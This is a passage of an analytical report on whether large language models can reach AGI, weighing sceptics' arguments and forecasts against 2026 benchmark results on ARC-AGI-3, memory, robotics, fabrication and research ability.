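These are real problems, but "no progress" is wrong for at least two of them. A model has to divide software tasks that take people many hours into smaller tasks to complete them, and METR's time horizons have grown at 80% success as well as at 50%. Two of the examples concern game-playing programs rather than LLMs. Training an LLM takes an enormous amount of text, but the trained model can often use a made-up word correctly after seeing it once.

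The claim is strongest for continual learning, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A sceptic could also make the weaker claim that all six problems remain unsolved. That is easier to defend, but it leaves open how hard the problems are. They could take anything from a year of engineering to a century of basic research.

### Seventy-six per cent

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI (2025) collected 475 responses for a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

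Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as doubt about scaling up LLMs. The question covered all current approaches, not just LLMs, but it asked only about making them bigger, which is much narrower than the headline. Someone who expects LLMs to reach human level in 2028 with one new invention should also answer "unlikely", so the 76% may include people who disagree about almost everything else.

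Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions about, and just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, the study of AI with a physical body. If similar shares answered the questions on AGI, the 76% figure is based on answers from between 150 and 260 people who found the topic interesting enough to respond.

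The survey gives Marcus some support. In it, 61.8% of respondents said at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is unclear what "half" means, since it could refer to lines of code, computing time or importance.

The report partly supports LeCun. Its chapter on embodied AI argues that a system that only reads or watches usually learns which things go together, while one that can act can test what causes what. But it also says that a body isn't strictly necessary for this, and that nothing intrinsic seems to prevent building robots with human-level abilities. The Decoder's *most ai researchers are skeptical about language models achieving agi* lists other weaknesses the report found, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. These overlap with the six problems, so the sceptics agree fairly well about what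 is missing.

### One breakthrough away

Khoja and Hiscott look at almost the same gaps and reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They sort the advances that could close these gaps into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" work is ordinary research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the invention of reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift is a change of basic method on the scale of the transformer. They then judge what it would take to close the gap in each ability for which GPT-5 lost points on the AGI Score.

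| Missing ability | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about images | OpenAI's models went from 44% to 71% on a spatial test in 15 months; people average 89% | Business as usual |
| Judging whether a video is physically plausible | Slightly better than chance | Business as usual |
| Solving visual puzzles | Scores 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles are in words | Business as usual |
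| Remembering spatial layouts | OpenAI's models went from 39% to 60%, still below people | Business as usual |
| Hearing and speaking | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest companies | Business as usual |
| Speed | Faster than people with text, slower at some tasks with images, sound or computers | Business as usual |
| Not making up facts | GPT-5 made up answers to over 30% of questions; Claude models did so far less often | Business as usual |
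| Storing new memories | Zero | Standard breakthrough |

Some of these judgements have good support. If scores on the spatial test kept rising at the same rate, they would reach the human average in ten months. And if a model solves a puzzle in words but not in pictures, the failure probably comes from its vision rather than its reasoning.

The evidence is weakest on understanding the physical world, as LeCun would expect. Scores on IntPhys 2 are only slightly above chance, so there is no upward trend to extend, and Khoja and Hiscott rely on the general observation that progress in AI tends to improve many abilities at once. That may be true, but they also have to assume that understanding of the physical world will improve with the others, which LeCun denies.

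Their argument about memory is also weak. They point out that the largest companies are now working on it and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said many promising ideas are close to current methods. But researchers have known since the 1980s that training a neural network on new material can erase what it learned before, because the same adjustable numbers store both. Having many people work on the problem makes a solution more likely, but it doesn't tell us how large an advance is needed.

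Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten points, so even a model that was perfect at everything else would need more than five of them. Reaching 95% would also require closing nearly all the other gaps. If each of the seven business-as-usual gaps had an independent 90% chance of closing in time, the chance that all seven would close would be 48%. With a 70% chance of the memory breakthrough as well, the combined chance would fall to 33%. The gaps aren't independent, since better vision would help with several of them, so Khoja's 50% isn't unreasonable, but it does require a lot of confidence that each gap will close.

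Dreyfus would have had the more basic objection that a list of known gaps leaves out the unexpected ones. He called common sense the "unexpected obstacle" of early AI. Khoja and Hiscott's forecast covers only the gaps that a particular test can detect, so a model could score 95% on that test and still be unable to do many jobs for a reason that nobody thought to test.

### Nine years or three

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that human-level AI could arrive soon even if LLMs can't get there. He thinks the important question is how large a paradigm shift human-level AI would need. He compares AI systems to species with common ancestors. All of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, and a human-level AI might share only an older one with them. On LeCun's view, that older ancestor could be deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. Human-level AI would then need a new invention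 about as important as the transformer, which dates from 2017.

To estimate how long that might take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Suppose *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough, and assume that we are equally likely to be at any point in the interval between that breakthrough and the next. We will wait longer than *t* more years only if the whole interval is longer than *T* + *t*. This means that the *T* years so far make up less than *T*/(*T* + *t*) of it. Since we are equally likely to be at any point, the chance of waiting longer than *t* is:

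*T* / (*T* + *t*)

The formula gives a 50% chance of waiting longer than *t* when *t* = *T*, so nine years after the transformer, the median wait is another nine years. It gives a 75% chance of waiting longer than *T*/3, or three years, which leaves a 25% chance of a shorter wait. For an advance as large as deep learning, 16 years after the last one, the same calculation gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance of waiting less than about five.

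Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI requires a new paradigm should give a 25% chance to one arriving within three to five years, which is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect to wait for AGI. The formula supports a long wait equally well, since it also implies a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance comparable to the transformer and more than 48 for one comparable to deep learning.

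We can apply the rule to Alexander's list of landmarks. He dates networks with several layers to 1967. Nine years later, in 1976, the rule would have given the same forecast as today, a median wait of nine years, but deep learning took another 34 years. In 2016, six years after deep learning, the rule would have given a median wait of six years, but the transformer arrived the next year. Neither result refutes the rule, which gave a 21% chance of waiting at least 34 years in the first case and a 14% chance of waiting no more than one year in the second.

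No such test could refute the rule. If someone applied it every year between two breakthroughs, its median wait would be too short in the first half of the interval and too long in the second, however long the interval was. The rule uses no information about AI except one date, and it would give the same answer for anything else that last happened nine years ago.

That date is open to dispute. Alexander's list also includes the 2024 "chain of thought" methods behind reasoning models. If we counted those as large enough, the median wait would fall from nine years to two. He also says that the time between advances usually stays about constant, because fields attract more researchers as discoveries get harder. But the last four intervals on his list are 43, seven, five and two years, which doesn't support that claim. They don't show that progress is speeding up either, because the advances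 differ in size.

The rule also covers only one breakthrough, and human-level AI may need more. If researchers can look for two at the same time and the searches are independent, the chance of finding both within *t* years is the square of the chance of finding one. If they can start looking for the second only after finding the first, finding both takes even longer. The table assumes the rule applies to each breakthrough separately, with *T* set to nine years.

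| Breakthroughs needed | Years for a 25% chance | Years for a 50% chance | Years for a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Two, at the same time | 9 | 22 | 58 |
| Two, one after the other | 12 | 28 | 70 |

If two breakthroughs are needed instead of one, the chance of having everything within three years falls from 25% to about 6% if the searches run at the same time, and to about 4% if they don't. The dispute between Khoja and the person with the list of six problems therefore matters more than the exact number of years since 2017.

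Even so, Alexander's argument works well against extreme confidence. Some sceptics put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Sceptics also stress that nobody can predict progress in basic research. If so, nobody can be nearly certain that a single breakthrough won't happen in the next six years. Under the rule, the chance of one is 40%.

### When scaling stops

A new method also has to become a useful product, and it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander expects the next method to take less time, because companies spent most of those five years building larger models and now have the computers. He expects companies to stay with LLMs for as long as bigger models keep getting better. If bigger models stopped getting better, he thinks companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives, and then progress would continue from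 where it had left off.

Mitchell's history suggests that it could go much worse. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, AI fell short of what its supporters had promised, and funding and jobs disappeared for years. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications. If LLMs stopped improving, investors might stop paying for the computers that Alexander is counting on. The new method might also need something the companies don't have. For example, a model that learns by acting in the physical world might need years of data from robots, which those computers wouldn't provide.

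On the other hand, LLMs earn a lot of money, which the AI of the 1970s never did. Even if they stopped improving, companies could keep selling them and use some of the income to look for a replacement.

### Building rockets at an aircraft factory

LLMs could also speed up the search for a method that replaces them. They can write code, run experiments and read far more papers than any person. Alexander expects AI research to go even faster once AIs contribute to it, and METR found that this is already happening at Anthropic.

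How much this helps depends on what slows the search. Suppose people would need nine years to find the missing method, half spent coding and running experiments and half deciding what to try. If LLMs made the coding and experiments ten times as fast but didn't help with the decisions, the search would still take almost five years. Making that work a thousand times as fast would save only another five months. To shorten the search much further, LLMs would have to get better at choosing what to try, which takes judgement, and METR found them weaker at that.

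An LLM can help people find the missing method without being able to invent anything itself, just as a microscope can help a biologist discover bacteria. Some sceptics think relying on LLMs in this way is circular, because people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things. That objection only works against an LLM that is supposed to find the method alone.

Brooks's own analogy is consistent with this kind of help. No aircraft ever flew to the Moon, but two companies that had made fighter planes in the Second World War, North American Aviation and Grumman, later built the Apollo spacecraft.

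## How do the systems of 2026 perform on the abilities said to be missing?

In 2025, sceptics and optimists mostly agreed that LLMs learned badly in unfamiliar situations, forgot everything new between sessions, misjudged the physical world, made up facts, and had done little original research. GPT-5's ability scores date from that year. The strongest models of November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are several releases newer. The evidence about these newer models is much better for some of these abilities than for others.

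### Games without instructions

The best evidence concerns unfamiliar situations and comes from the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has already learned.

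The games rely only on things that people understand very early in life, such as the fact that objects persist, fall and bounce. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers had a program make a million random moves to check that nobody could win a level beyond the first by luck.

The score compares the number of moves a player needs on each level with a human baseline, rather than measuring the share of games won. *Schema* (2026), which tests a system for exploring unknown environments, explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra moves is quadratic. A player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the amount of thinking a player does has no effect on the score.

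This scoring makes weak models look even weaker, because a model that wins only the tutorial levels scores close to zero. In March 2026 the best score was 0.5%. The table adds later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Month (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
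| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't state which harness (the software around the model) it used for the November scores. It lists them in the same column as GPT-6 Astra's higher score, so they may also come from the more helpful harness.

### What the model forgot between moves

Astra's two scores differ because of what the model could remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why its models had been doing so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so each turn it had to work out the game again from that record. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped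 the oldest part.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises the old parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to make comparisons fair.

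OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra led to a similar conclusion. ARC Prize ran the model on the 55 games it reserves for its own evaluations, using both its Standard harness and a new "Provider Adapter" that retains the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. It reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks.

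| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, it hardly matters how much the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with this harness and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the runs where both harnesses solved a game, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.7 times as fast.

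TNW's headline understates the model's contribution, though, because it took both a better model and a better harness to get close to 100%. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. But Astra scored 62.7% with that same harness, eight times as much as Sol. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only preserves what the model has worked out. With a similar setup from OpenAI, Sol still scored below 40% on the public games.

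The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Standard harness gives the model a scratch pad but takes away its memory of its earlier thinking. Even so, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

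### Better than which human?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

That baseline is higher than an average person's performance. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The ARC Prize Foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that every tester solved every game. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. If that is about right, Astra may have beaten the average tester even with the Standard harness. The comparison is rough because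 the 48% and Astra's 62.7% come from different games.

People are still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $342 per game ($18,817 for 55 games).

Leading models tended either to fail a game or, once they understood its rules, to play it about as efficiently as a person usually does. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it could solve. Astra wrote itself notes in a kind of algebra, giving the positions of objects and the exact order of its planned moves. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for fighting and for predicting patrols.

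One reason for caution is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier tests, which used still puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A developer can have a model invent thousands of puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the correct ones. The same method could work for games, because a program can check whether the player has won. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar ones.

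Some evidence comes from outside the test. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a great deal about the original.

The leading models have caught up with people on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Other models are still far behind, including some that do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2 and 6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 84% and 72%. Differences between harnesses may explain part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but being able to solve static puzzles is clearly not enough for exploring a game.

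### After the game ends

Continual learning requires much more than learning the rules of a game and using them five minutes later. In ARC-AGI-3, the model's notes last for one game, so the test doesn't measure whether playing 50 games makes a model better at the 51st, or whether it could still play the first one a week later.

The memory tests on which GPT-5 scored zero continue in a new session. Keeping the model's reasoning or summarising its conversation wouldn't help with these tests, because the new session starts without the saved reasoning or the summary.

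In 2025, Khoja and Hiscott thought a real solution might need lasting changes to the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. Amodei had suggested that a model could update its weights while reading the material in front of it. A convincing demonstration would be a model that learned a game on Monday and played it well on Friday, in a new session with no notes.

Companies have found ways to keep very long projects going without such a memory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model spent eight days coordinating more than 1,000 subagents, which are copies that each do part of the work. Anthropic says the result starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen.

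A software project is unusually easy to continue without a memory, because most of what the workers have done is in the code. A new subagent can read the files, run the tests and carry on. The same approach would work less well for a salesperson, whose knowledge of the customers is mostly in their head. Anthropic also chose this example, so it is evidence of what the system can do but not of how often it succeeds.

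Some complaints about these models are consistent with losing track of long tasks. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* cites tests by Snorkel AI in which Fable 5.1 tended to fail by losing valid work partway through. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes users' complaints that the model repeated steps in loops and stopped in the middle of long tasks to ask strange questions. These failures could have other causes, such as poor judgement about when to ask for help.

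The gap in finishing long projects has therefore narrowed, and much of the improvement seems to come from the files and software around the model. None of these results measures whether a model can keep what it learns.

### Seeing and handling things

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is almost no evidence of visual ability. Human testers looked at a picture, but the models got each frame as text, according to OpenAI. The format matters because models can do much worse on a puzzle when it looks different. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some of the older ARC puzzles without changing their logic. The models' performance dropped sharply, though people would hardly notice the difference.

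In 2025, models fell short of people on spatial and video tests. The newer results below come from other tests, so we can't calculate how much of the gap has closed.

Models have become better at using what is on a screen. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long per task.

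The improvement in controlling robots is larger. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, GPT-6 Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.2 64.9%. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so its score more than doubled in about two months. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic says the model improved even on tasks it hadn't been trained on. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that LLMs lack the understanding of the world needed to act in it. But a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as the way a bag crumples differently every time.

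Real robots have also improved, at least in factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A factory has the same parts and good lighting every day, so we can't measure progress by comparing this rate with the previous model's 36% for light bulbs. Even in those conditions, a robot that sorts 1,000 parts will get about 40 wrong if the 96% applies to each part.

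The gap in vision and physical skill has narrowed, and on RoboDojo a newer model seems to account for most of the change. Understanding of physics is harder to judge, because a system can learn which movements usually succeed without being able to tell that a ball in a video has passed through a wall. IntPhys 2 tests that ability directly, unlike the robot and computer-use tests.

### Made-up answers

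Without internet search, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on the SimpleQA test. To do well on it, a model must know a lot and decline to answer when it is unsure.

OpenAI's newer claims concern work with documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which the model must find facts in several documents and use them in a piece of work. If the model invents a citation or makes another serious factual error, the work scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

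That could be very good or still quite bad, because the doubling could be from 45% to 90% or from 5% to 10%. A model can also fail for reasons other than making things up, such as leaving out a requirement, so we can't tell from the ratio how often Astra makes things up.

A result on AA-AnalystAgent is more informative about reliability. The benchmark consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy must be between 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, and 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. Someone who asks a question only once can't tell whether it is one that the model sometimes gets wrong.

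Because these benchmarks make the documents available, a model that reads the right page doesn't need to remember the fact, and a person can check its answer against the page. This makes the results more relevant to office work than SimpleQA's, but they can't show whether models invent less when they answer from memory, or how large the gap in fabrication is.

### Problems with known answers

Among the kinds of work that used to require researchers, models have improved most clearly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%.

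The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, so faulty questions may have caused some of the early failures. But the corrections can't account for a rise from 5% to 98%. Astra's 98% means it solved all but one of the 43 Tier 4 problems in the new version.

Solving these problems is only part of research, because someone has already chosen a question that has an answer. Open problems are a better test. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been working on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected whichever single link we remove, we can choose a collection of loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. Solving it is much stronger evidence of originality than a test score, although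 people had picked the problem and knew it was worth solving.

Choosing a question and deciding what the results mean seem to be harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the model is no longer the best available. The study is still valuable because the judges knew the questions well and didn't work for the company that made the model.

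Most of the more impressive claims about AI research come from AI companies. In September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built the "research intern" it had planned for that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

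Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. A rise that large probably reflects a real change, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as leading. For example, if Claude proposes ten projects and a senior researcher rejects nine, the researcher could reasonably say that either of them led the tenth.

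OpenAI's safety classification supports the same conclusion. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public system with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. In biology, Anthropic says that its Mythos 5.2 model found a new way to predict the structure of the protein shells that can deliver gene therapies. The method was accurate for 28 of the 34 shells it was tried on.

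Recent advances in cryptography may be a much larger example. In December, US government agencies issued a statement on them, and eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. In *AI #197*, thezvi treats this as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody has planned for, but was still waiting for the details.

The gap in research ability has narrowed a great deal and has nearly closed for hard problems whose answers can be checked. Better models must account for much of this, but agents also run code and experiments, so it is difficult to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. There is much less independent evidence on open-ended research.

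### Has AGI arrived?

Huang and Brockman think AGI has arrived, but the results above support that conclusion only if the definition of AGI leaves out lasting memory. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that the game scores don't show whether Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 points on a newer version of the test, but this doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

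ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" but refused to call it AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are too limited to show this ability, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite way to win. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard for AGI after Astra passed.

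This position is reasonable, because failing a test that people find easy is evidence that a system isn't at human level, while passing removes only one reason for doubt. Failures need checking too, since the low scores before September were partly due to a harness that deleted the model's thoughts. But ARC Prize may soon read too much into failures, because it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Few people have ever made an important innovation, and fewer could improve a frontier AI model, so a system could fail both tests and still be at human level.

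The experience of GPT-6.2 Astra's users supports ARC Prize's caution. The model scored 100% on the games but 62 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind Fable 5.2's 65. It did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the same firm's index for coding agents. thezvi concluded that it was more intelligent and less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. An OpenAI employee said that changes made shortly before the launch partly explained the gap between the early reviews and the public's reaction.

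Some critics want AI to be more reliable before they call it AGI. The Entrepreneur article quotes one view that AGI is "the point where you can trust the output without checking". That is reasonable to want from software, but it is stricter than human level, since companies employ auditors and editors to check people's work.

Others still think AGI is years away. Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade, and complained that the industry was predicting too much. He made that estimate before any of the results in this section came out, and within two months he was much more impressed with AI agents. LeCun hasn't changed his mind, and repeated his case against LLMs in September 2026, the month Astra came out. Hassabis estimates that AGI will arrive much sooner, in 2028 or 2029, but this also implies that something is still missing.

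In August 2025 Hassabis named memory as one of the main missing abilities, according to Khoja and Hiscott. ARC-AGI-3 gives little reason to revise that view, since a person can finish most of its games in a few minutes.
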